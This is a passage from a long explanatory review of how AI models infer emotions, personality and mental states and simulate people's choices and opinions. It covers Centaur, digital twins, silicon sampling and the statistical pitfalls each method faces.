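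People from different cultures can also interpret the same facial expression differently. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed gasp that Americans call fear as a threat. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a study of professional actors, who used many different facial expressions for the same emotion and similar expressions for different emotions.

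Researchers on the other side argue that a face contains more information than people can see. Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, filmed 110 students with ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras, which together pick up changes in blood flow and temperature as well as movement. The students watched 150 short videos chosen to cause disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no emotion. A classifier then predicted which kind of video a student was watching, and each test used a student absent from the training data. It was right 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Differences in how pleasant and arousing the videos were did not fully explain the facial patterns, which counts against the view that a face conveys only pleasantness and arousal.

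This is good evidence that the body responds somewhat differently to different emotions, but much weaker evidence that a camera in an office could tell what an employee feels. Even with the students' heads on a chin rest and only five options to choose from, the classifier was wrong more often than right. Responses were labelled by the kind of video, which matched the students' own reports 71% of the time. The same videos appeared in training and testing, so the result applies to new people but not to new situations.

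Barrett and colleagues can accept these results because they agree that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, and that faces carry social information. They object to diagnosing a particular person's emotion from the face alone, and that objection still stands when accuracy is 44% under laboratory conditions.

Results from the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 don't settle it either, because the tests above score them on posed faces or against viewers' judgments. Barrett and colleagues argue that the meaning of a face depends on its context, so models that also process the person's words may still help by using some of that context.

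### Voices and the speaker's own account

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) studied the gap between how people sound to others and how they feel. They trained models on podcast recordings from more than 2,000 speakers, which listeners had labelled for activation (from calm to excited) and valence (from negative to positive). They then tested the models on recordings of new people who had rated their own feelings straight after speaking.

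They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

It works like an ordinary correlation, but it also falls when the predictions are consistently too high or too low, or vary too much or too little.

| What the model had to predict | Activation, from the voice | Valence, from the voice | Valence, from the transcript |
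|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' ratings of new podcast clips | 0.65 | 0.60 | about 0.55 |
| Listeners' ratings of the new monologues | 0.48 | 0.42 | about 0.63 |
| The speakers' own ratings of those monologues | 0.03 | 0.26 | about 0.31 |

For activation, the voice model was somewhat less accurate on new recordings, and it lost nearly all its remaining accuracy when the target changed from the listeners' opinion to the speaker's. Its predictions indicated who sounded excited but gave almost no information about who felt excited. For valence, each of the two changes reduced accuracy by about the same amount, and some accuracy remained.

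Human listeners had the same trouble. Agreement between their ratings of the monologues and the speakers' own was −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence, so the models did about as well as the people whose ratings they were trained on. A larger model trained on the same ratings would probably have the same limit. Observers often agree with one another, which can make their ratings look more objective than they are. In *Estimating the valence and arousal of dyadic conversations*, for instance, two observers' ratings of valence had a consistency of 0.87.

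El-Tawil and colleagues got much better results with a set of acted conversations, where the voice model reached 0.53 for the speakers' own ratings of their activation. But the speakers had rated themselves later, while watching their recordings, so they were partly in the position of observers.

What people talk about also affects how well a model can estimate their emotions. A language model's estimates of valence had an agreement of 0.8 with the speakers for the most personally significant monologues, and near zero for the least significant. The same model had classified the monologues by significance, so the result needs confirmation from human raters. It is plausible, though, that people reveal more when describing their own divorce than when describing a film.

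### Emotion in written messages

Text is easy to collect, and the EU ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools covers faces and voices but not text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people supplied 729 of their own social media posts and marked the emotions in each, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts.

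The language models did better than the human readers, but neither did well. Averaged over the emotions, the models found half of those the writers had marked in their own posts, and 38% of the models' labels matched the writers'. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer found 29% of the marked emotions, and readers from other groups found 24%. Telling the models about the writer's background helped only slightly. The writers' labels aren't a perfect record of their feelings, because they were marking what a post expressed, up to a year after writing it.

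One use for this technology is customer service. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' own emotion labels for their chat messages with those of outside annotators, and found that annotators sometimes labelled a message neutral when the customer had been annoyed. A company that trained its software on annotators' labels could miss customers who are annoyed but polite.

### From Facebook likes to language models

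Personality is more stable than emotion, and researchers usually measure it with a self-report questionnaire on the Big Five traits. In the 2010s researchers found that they could predict these scores from the pages that people had "liked" on Facebook, using a statistical model that linked users' likes to their questionnaire answers. Marengo and Montag reviewed this work, along with similar studies of posts and activity logs, in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*. Advertisers took an interest in such scores, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal made the method notorious.

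Other researchers counted words with LIWC, a program that sorts a person's words into categories such as pronouns and negative emotion. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis, Oostrom and colleagues, 2022) combined 31 samples with 85,724 people in total. All 52 word categories together explained 5.1% of the variation in self-reported personality on average, and 38.5% when the personality scores came from observers. Words, like voices, are a better guide to the impression someone makes than to how they describe themselves. Self-descriptions can be wrong, though, and an observer may sometimes be more accurate.

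Language models can infer personality traits without special training. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer users' traits from their Facebook status updates. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that the models' inferences correlated with users' own scores at 0.29 to 0.33, which means they accounted for roughly 8% to 11% of the variation in those scores.

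Later studies differ on how good the newer models are. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven language models score people's personalities from their streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched participants' self-reports about as well as ratings by people who know the person usually do, and the average of the seven models' scores matched best.

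Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found much less. They gave three models the transcripts of 518 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The models gave nearly the same scores when the researchers repeated the test, but the best correlation for any trait was only 0.25. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* tested a newer model, GPT-5 mini, also on 518 interviews. Its correlations reached at most 0.158 and were close to zero for most traits.

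The kind of text may explain some of the difference. People who say whatever comes to mind choose their own subjects, and that choice may be revealing, whereas a scripted interview covers the same subjects with everyone. Zhu and colleagues also measured personality with only ten questions, two for each trait, which limits how high any correlation can go. Training matters too. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that accuracy rose as researchers customised the model for the task, and was lowest when they prompted a model without training it.

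Trait scores can reveal other private facts. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the scores from Wright and colleagues' study also predicted people's stress, social behaviour and whether they had a mental health diagnosis. Questionnaire answers reveal even more. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), language models used people's Big Five answers to predict their answers to other psychological questionnaires, almost as accurately as algorithms trained on the data. Someone who obtains a person's old personality test could therefore estimate many things that person never agreed to disclose.

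### A commercial claim of 90%

On 12 November 2026 the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". Customers supply interview transcripts, emails or chats, and the model rates the person on 50 traits and simulates how they might respond in different situations. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) reports that the company claims 90% predictive accuracy. The company says it checked the model against established psychological tests and participants' later behaviour, using research with more than 7,000 people.

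The 90% figure measures how often a model is right, while the 5% from word counts measures how much of the variation in a trait it explains. If the task is to say whether somebody is above or below average on a trait, and scores follow a bell curve, a model that explains 5% of the variation will be right about 57% of the time. Being right 90% of the time would take a correlation of 0.95, which means explaining about 90% of the variation, and no study described above comes close to that.

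Thorsten-4 may be predicting something easier. If nine in ten new employees stay for at least three months, a program that predicts "will stay" for everybody is 90% accurate but useless for choosing between candidates. The claim is hard to interpret without knowing which behaviour the model predicted, how accurate a simple guess would have been, and whether the people it was tested on were also in its training data. At the launch, the company also cited a 37% return for a trading strategy based on its signals. That return came from testing and did not account for trading costs, and the company disclosed no return from live trading.

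MoveTheNeedle.news suggests a fair test for recruitment, which is to follow candidates after they are hired and see how they handle real disagreements at work. Until millionways publishes results from a test like this, employers shouldn't rely much on the 90% figure when hiring.

### Following moods with phones and wearables

Digital phenotyping means estimating a person's mental state from data their devices collect in everyday life. A phone can record movement, calls and screen use, and a wristband can record heart rate and sleep. Developers usually train the model to predict either scores on a depression or stress questionnaire or a diagnosis. Because the data arrive every day, the model could in principle detect a change in mental state between appointments.

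The devices measure behaviour, which may not match the person's experience of it. *People high in neuroticism report sleeping less* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study in which people prone to worry reported sleeping less, but the data from their wrist monitors did not match their reports. Diego's clinic would have to decide whether it wanted the wristband's data or his own account. The wristband may better measure how long he slept, but his belief that he sleeps badly could matter more to his treatment.

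Asking people to talk is an alternative to passive tracking. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, language models scored a few minutes of recorded diary for symptoms of most major kinds of mental illness. The scores correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average, about as well as ratings by relatives, friends and clinicians did in earlier research. They also tracked each person's day-to-day changes, which a measure of traits can't do. Companion chatbots collect this kind of material in ordinary use.

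A correlation of 0.42 leaves about 82% of the variation unexplained, and a model may do worse outside the group it was trained on. One common reason is that developers put some of a person's days into training and others into testing, so the model can learn to recognise the person. If someone was depressed all month, the model can link their usual route to work with depression without learning anything about mood. Testing only on people who weren't in the training data removes this shortcut.

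Testing a model on new people is not enough if the setting stays the same. *Emotion recognition in cross-linguistic legal context* tested its models on new participants, but everyone had watched the same 20 courtroom clips, and the paper warns that the results may not extend to other footage. Phone data has a similar problem, because the same behaviour can mean different things for different people. Three days at home might be a warning sign for a student during term but normal for someone who works from home.

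### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a detector works equally well everywhere, its alarms are less reliable where the state it detects is rare. Suppose an app flags 80% of users who are depressed (80% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 20% of those who aren't (80% specificity). If 5% of its 1,000 users are depressed, it flags 40 of those 50 people and 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 230 alarms, or about 17%, are correct.

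| Share of users who are depressed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 4% |

A developer who tests the app on equal numbers of depressed and healthy volunteers will find that 80% of its alarms are correct. If an employer then uses the same app on the whole staff, of whom 5% are depressed, only 17% of its alarms may be correct. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this drop, because the app classifies 80% of people correctly in both cases. An app that never raised an alarm would classify 95% of the staff correctly.

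The app is more useful for ruling out depression. Of the 770 people it doesn't flag, 760 are well. Developers can also set a stricter threshold so that it flags fewer people. If specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity stayed the same, 81% of the people it flags would be depressed, but a stricter threshold normally means missing more people who are ill.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the app responds to them. If it only offers the user a short questionnaire, 190 people lose a few minutes and 40 may get help sooner. If it reports to a manager, 190 healthy employees come under suspicion. Running the app every day makes this worse, since a user who is never depressed would still trigger a false alarm on about six days in a typical month.

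## Predicting what people will choose and answer

Clinics and companies usually want to know someone's mood because it affects what the person will do. Models of behaviour predict the person's next choice or answer directly, without estimating mood first. Developers train them on records of what people chose or answered. Centaur is the best-known model of people in general. Digital twins, which model one individual, usually combine an ordinary language model with a long record of that person's answers.

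### How Centaur works

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model made by Meta. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments and rewrote each participant's session as text, with the instructions first and then everything the participant saw and chose. Many of the experiments are bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines and have to find out which one pays best. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

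A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. The researchers continued this training on the transcripts but counted only the errors on participants' choices, so that Centaur would learn what people do rather than how psychologists word their instructions. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained an added set 0.15% as large. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

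For the main test, they trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and had it predict the choices of the other 10%. Before each prediction, Centaur received everything that had happened in the session so far, including the person's earlier choices. The score is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better. A model that is certain and right scores 0, and a coin toss between two options scores 0.69.

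Centaur averaged 0.44, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58. Specialised cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists have developed for particular tasks such as learning from rewards, averaged 0.56. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person went on to make, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

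Binz and colleagues then tried tasks that were missing from the training data.

| New task | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The first two tasks closely resemble the training data. In one, a story about magic carpets replaced a story about spaceships. In the other, people chose among three slot machines, whereas Centaur had trained on tasks with two machines and with more than three. Logical reasoning is a better test of generalisation because the researchers had kept all such experiments out of the training data. Centaur improved on Llama there too, and by more than on the other two tasks.

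### Taking away the instructions

People can't do an experiment properly without seeing its instructions, so a model that still predicts their choices well without them may be relying on patterns in the data that have little to do with the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur does this on the four tasks where it had fitted people best.

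Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways. One version left out the instructions but kept the description of what happened on each trial. Another replaced the instructions with a false instruction to always answer J. The most extreme version removed everything except the list of keys the participant had pressed. They argued that a model that understood the tasks should perform at about chance without the instructions, and should answer J when told to.

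Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it was given only the list of keys. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat a choice or alternate.

The result with false instructions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text still contained the participant's earlier choices, and the real participant had never been told to answer J. A careful human reader would soon notice that the participant was ignoring the instruction and would stop using it to predict their choices. Leaving out the instructions doesn't hide the task completely either. In one task, people decide whether to plant trees in a garden, and the record of each trial includes the tree's features and the points at stake.

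The list of keys is harder to dismiss, because it contains no information about the task. At least some of Centaur's advantage over the specialised models must come from habits in how people press keys. These habits are real, so it is legitimate to use them to predict the next choice, but they won't help much in predicting how people respond to a new situation.

Centaur did best on all four tasks when it had the original text, so it makes some use of the context. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that Liu and Ding had not refuted the wider research programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science's questions.

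### Letting Centaur make its own choices

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating the person. Someone playing two slot machines might pick one 50 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and pick the other for the next 50. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be wrong only once. But if the model played the game itself, it would never switch.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in Centaur. Centaur played a game in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 rounds. It adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that now paid out less often. Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting people's choices in this game, but its own play after the swap looked more natural.

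Centaur was also tested on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. In this test, people sort cards by a hidden rule and have to notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one. A specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting and simulating people's choices.

The two teams disagree about a third task, in which people have either one choice left or six. People explore more when they have six, since they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people (an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur picked the better option, and found neither the effect of having more choices left nor the improvement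 people show as they go along. Because average scores can match even when the pattern the task was designed to reveal is missing, anyone using Centaur as a stand-in for people should check the specific behaviour they care about.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Their paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, attributes such implausible behaviour to the model's lack of basic human limits. A language model can access every word of its input, whereas a person can hold only a few items in mind at once.

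Bowers and his colleagues also share Samuel Forbes's objection that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method would fit almost any data with regularities, whether or not the data came from people. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on an experiment in which participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial agent. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about the agent. This shows that Centaur is tuned to human behaviour, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a copy trained on the agent's moves might have done just as well with the agent. The objection matters most to psychologists, since a company that only wants a forecast doesn't need a theory as long as the situation resembles the training data.

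### Later work by Centaur's developers

Two 2026 papers by members of the Centaur team are relevant to these criticisms. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected a larger dataset, Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses better than the model it was built on, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The gain is small to moderate, but hard to explain if Centaur had only memorised its training experiments. The result doesn't answer Namazova and colleagues' criticism, because the test again measured prediction of the next response.

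In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur can be useful even though it differs from people in some ways. They built an automated system in which AI agents propose two theories of how people choose between products, design experiments to tell the theories apart, and rewrite the one that does worse. The system ran for 25 rounds with Centaur in place of human participants. They then tested the final theories on ten experiments with real people.

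The better of the two theories was typically off by about 14 percentage points when predicting the share of people who would choose a given product. Two classic theories were off by 33 and 40 points. Theories that the same system had found using human participants were off by about 13 points, but they had an advantage because the system had developed them on the same ten experiments.

This worked because the simulator only had to favour the better of two theories, which is easier than predicting every choice correctly. It also helped that the task was similar to one in Centaur's training data. People got no feedback on their choices, and each choice was independent of the last, so the problems with adapting over time couldn't arise. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training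 data. Centaur therefore seems useful for generating ideas to test on people, but not for replacing those tests.

### Building a twin of one person

Centaur's only information about a person is their earlier choices in the same experiment, while a twin of an individual starts with much more. Developers usually create a twin without training a model. They put the person's interview transcript or survey answers into the prompt of a general language model, add a new question, and tell the model to answer as that person would. The same model can serve as a twin of anyone whose record is in the prompt.

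In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used this method to build twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. They tested the twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The twins matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they took the survey again. This result helped to launch a company, Simile, which has raised $100 million.

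The 85% doesn't mean that the twins got 85% of the answers right. People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers ask them the same questions again two weeks later and divide:

normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's own accuracy two weeks later

A score of 1 means that the twin predicts a person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do. This correction is sensible because no twin should have to predict random changes of mind, but it also raises every score, including those of bad models. If people match their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.82, a guess with an accuracy of 0.63 gets a corrected score of 0.77.

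Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If someone explains their politics at length in an interview, it is easy for their digital twin to predict which party they support.

Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues published in 2025, contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Each person spent almost two and a half hours answering them over four sessions. The questions cover personality, reasoning, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases, and what people would pay for products. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the accuracy of AI twins modeled on these people as about 0.72, or 0.88 after dividing by how consistently people repeated their own answers. But that first test didn't compare the twins with simpler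 models, and the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the human participants.

### The Columbia mega-study

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news story, attitudes to hiring algorithms and interest in a job. They registered the studies and outcomes in advance. Each person's twin, running on GPT-4.1, then took the same surveys.

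Their accuracy score is one minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's length. This gives weak models high scores. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, answering at random gives an accuracy of 0.62 and always answering 4 gives 0.71, although neither method uses any information about the person.

The researchers therefore compared the full twins with three simpler alternatives. One had only 14 demographic facts about the person, such as age, income and political party. The second had no personal information, and the third gave random answers.

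| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the twins' accuracy came from the language model's general idea of how people answer. Knowing everything about a person added 0.014 to that, and the gain over demographics alone was too small to distinguish from chance. (The model that knew nothing still had a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

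Correlations improved more than accuracy. For a measure of how little control people felt they had, using the full record instead of demographics only raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who answer 2 and 4. If both twins answer 3, each is wrong by one point, and their answers don't distinguish the two people. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still wrong by one point, but they put the two people in the right order.

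The correlation averaged 0.197 but varied a lot between outcomes. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and clearly positive for 97. The twins did relatively well on questions about personality, social judgment and technology. They did worse on politics, and on questions where one answer makes a better impression, because they tended to give that answer more often than people do.

Averaging over many twins didn't remove the errors. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, which is about the typical error of a survey of ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because they all use the same language model and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

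### Two correlations with different meanings

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation than 0.197, but they calculated it across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. To see how much this matters, suppose two people answer four questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model that knows nothing about either person predicts the same typical answers for both.

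| Question | Person A | Person B | Model's answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honesty important? | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Should schools be safe? | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Is littering acceptable? | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Do you enjoy long queues? | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Across the four questions, the model's predicted answers correlate with each person's actual answers at 0.98, because it has learned that nearly everyone values honesty and dislikes queues. But it predicts the same answers for A and B on every question, so it can't predict how people differ, including which of the two cares more about honesty.

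A high correlation across questions may be enough for an application that produces a believable character. But a clinic choosing which patients need a reminder, or a campaign choosing which voters to contact, needs a high correlation across people.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations across questions and across people for the same twins. The correlations across questions were medium to large. Most of those across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

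### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the twins' mistakes and identified five.

The most general problem is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The personal record also moved a full twin's answers only a short way from those of a model given no information about the person. The average gap between their answers was 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.252 between the twin and the person it imitated.

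Whether this is a fault depends on how the twins are used. A forecaster with little information should stay close to the average. If the best available predictor correlates with people's answers at 0.2, its predictions should have a fifth of the spread of the real answers. But a researcher who uses twins in place of survey participants needs their answers to vary as much as real people's do, and will otherwise conclude that people agree with one another more than they do.

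Stereotyping is another distortion. The full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographics-only models (a gap of 0.132) than to those of the people they represented. In a study of hidden fees, conservatives were less likely than liberals to support regulating prices, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support. Zhang and Ma suggest that this can happen because a model told that someone is 65 may also assume that the person is retired, in poor health and on a lower income, even if none of this is true.

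Twins also represent some groups better than others, which the study calls representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A health service that relied on twins might therefore misjudge its poorer patients most often.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins' answers showed more trust than those of the people they represented, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They also showed more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising. Because of this last bias, a company that used twins to predict whether customers would object to being profiled could underestimate the objections.

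Finally, the twins' answers were too rational and too accurate. They answered factual questions almost perfectly, while people did not. Zhang and Ma found the same with other models. When they tested whether an irrelevant number would influence estimates of how many countries Africa has, three models gave the right answer, 54, at least 92% of the time. When asked about a vaccine with a small risk, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but the twins' refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% for five of the models.

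### Experiments on twins

Excessive rationality might suggest that twins always underestimate how easily people are influenced. In the Columbia experiments, the errors went both ways.

| What the experiment tested | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Whether thinking about accuracy reduces sharing of false news | No clear effect | Clear effect |
| Whether more people agree to donate organs if that is the default | No effect | Strong effect |
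| Whether more people choose green energy if that is the default | Effect | No effect |
| Whether adding a worse option makes a similar, better one more popular | Effect | No effect |
| Whether writing about gratitude makes people feel grateful | Weaker effect | Stronger effect |

Peng and colleagues think the language model's exposure to published research explains some of these results. The organ donation study is famous and was probably covered in the model's training data, so the twins reproduced the published finding even though the real participants didn't. The twins missed a real effect in the green energy experiment, which used a new design. A developer who checks twins only against famous experiments may be testing how well the model has memorized psychology papers.

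These errors are hard to anticipate. The researchers asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both humans and twins. Their range of predictions included the true effect on humans in all five experiments, but did not include the effect on twins in three. Someone who tests a message on twins therefore can't rely on experience with real people to recognize a wrong result.

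### Newer models, fine-tuning and better data

Peng and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and none made significantly better twins than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off.

Zhang and Ma tested several later models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on the original Twin-2K-500 questions. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, about the same as in the original study. DeepSeek V4-Flash showed some progress on biases, reproducing 11 of the 16 experimental effects found in people. The other models reproduced between five and seven.

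The way companies train models may be part of the problem. Binz and colleagues' 2026 paper found that the assistants companies make from raw language models were usually worse at predicting people than the raw models themselves. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The raw models kept improving, but training an assistant to be more helpful and more often correct also seems to make it less like a person who gets things wrong. Most twins use assistants because assistants are easier to instruct.

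The same paper tested whether a model predicts people better when its prompt includes their age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. It found almost no effect, between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. This result may not hold for survey twins, because the models in that test were already given the person's earlier choices in the experiment, which probably left less for these details to add.

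Fine-tuning, meaning further training on human answers, has had mixed results. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to fill in hidden answers from Twin-2K-500. The twins were no better on the new studies, and the model became worse at following formatting instructions. Twins built on Centaur were more accurate than those built on Llama but less accurate than those built on GPT-4.1. Centaur was trained on one choice at a time and never on descriptions of people, so the comparison may understate what a model trained for this purpose could do.

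The relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount. In Zhang and Ma's study, twins given a selection of a person's most relevant earlier answers predicted that person's answers to a Big Five questionnaire nearly as well as twins given the full record. Both did much better than twins given demographics. Using some real participants' answers to correct the twins' average errors afterwards brought their averages close to the real ones but barely improved the correlations across people.

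*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested digital twins that infer a person's personality from their writing. In many cases, the predictions were close to what the model would have predicted for anyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. Here too, a low average error did not mean that a model had identified what was distinctive about a person.

Twins may also be poor at following how people change. Zhang and Ma used surveys that had followed the same people through the COVID-19 pandemic, and told the models the date and what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but their predictions hardly improved. A record of someone's past answers mostly describes their traits, so a twin built from it may miss how recent events have changed them.

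Some of the difficulty comes from the data rather than the language models. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program, XGBoost, on the same personal records, along with up to 650 participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Its predictions for the remaining participants still had a correlation below 0.29 with their actual answers. More than 500 answers about a person's personality, reasoning and preferences apparently contain only limited information about how that person will answer a question on an unrelated subject.

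By that standard the twins did fairly well. To match their correlation of about 0.2, XGBoost needed a new set of answers from roughly 180 people for every question, while the twins needed none. This is their main practical advantage, and it is largest when a question is too new, urgent or sensitive to put to real people first. In those cases, though, there are also no human answers to check the twins against.

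## Tracking and simulating public opinion

Campaigns, companies and governments use AI to study the opinions of whole populations in three ways: measuring what people think now from their posts and searches, using synthetic respondents to fill in survey answers, and simulating how opinion will move after a message or an event. A system can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so a claim to "model public opinion" means little unless the developer says which task they tested.

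### Measuring opinion from posts and searches

To measure opinion online, analysts collect posts on a subject and have a model label each one as for, against or neutral. Even a fairly good classifier can distort the total. Suppose that 10% of posts oppose a new law. The classifier recognises 80% of those, but it also mislabels 10% of the other posts as opposed. It will report that 17% of posts oppose the law (0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%). Analysts who know these error rates can work backwards:

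true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. Finding the error rates requires labelling a new sample of posts by hand for each subject.

People who post online differ from the public as a whole, and a few of them write most of the posts. Analysts therefore try to count each author once, estimate the author's age, sex and region, and weight each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. For example, if people under 40 are 80% of the authors but 40% of the population, they get a weight of 0.5 and everyone else gets a weight of 3. If 60% of the younger authors and 30% of the older ones support a law, support falls from 54% before weighting to 42% after it.

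Weighting posts by age works only if older people who post think like older people who don't. That is doubtful, because people often post about a law when they feel strongly about it, and weighting can't recover the views of people who say nothing. Search data covers more people, but someone who looks up a candidate may admire or detest them, so it tracks attention better than opinion.

The method can still work where good benchmarks exist. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* describes a system that uses language models to estimate voting intentions from social media users' content. In early September 2024, the system estimated support at 47% for Donald Trump and 48% for Kamala Harris, close to other national polls. A presidential election is a favourable case because analysts know much more about who votes for which party than about who will support a law that nobody has polled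 on before.

### Synthetic respondents

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling" in 2023. They gave a language model a real survey participant's characteristics, such as age, sex, race and party, and asked it to answer as that person would. Repeating this for many participants produces an artificial sample. Unlike a digital twin, a synthetic respondent is usually based on only a few facts, and the aim is to match a group rather than a person. Researchers often generate several answers for each participant. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), which applied the method to cultural tastes, produced 554,940 synthetic responses from 9,249 real respondents.

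The usual test compares the percentages for each question in the simulated and real answers. This can miss serious errors in how answers to different questions are related. Suppose half the public wants lower taxes, and the same half wants less public spending. A model could get both percentages right while assigning the answers independently. A quarter of its respondents would then want lower taxes but not less spending, and a campaign could design a message for this group even though it doesn't exist in the real public.

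Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six language models for this fault. They used 100 questions from a US survey of values and 100 from a US election survey, and treated each respondent's full set of answers as a point in space. They then calculated:

coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest synthetic respondent / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

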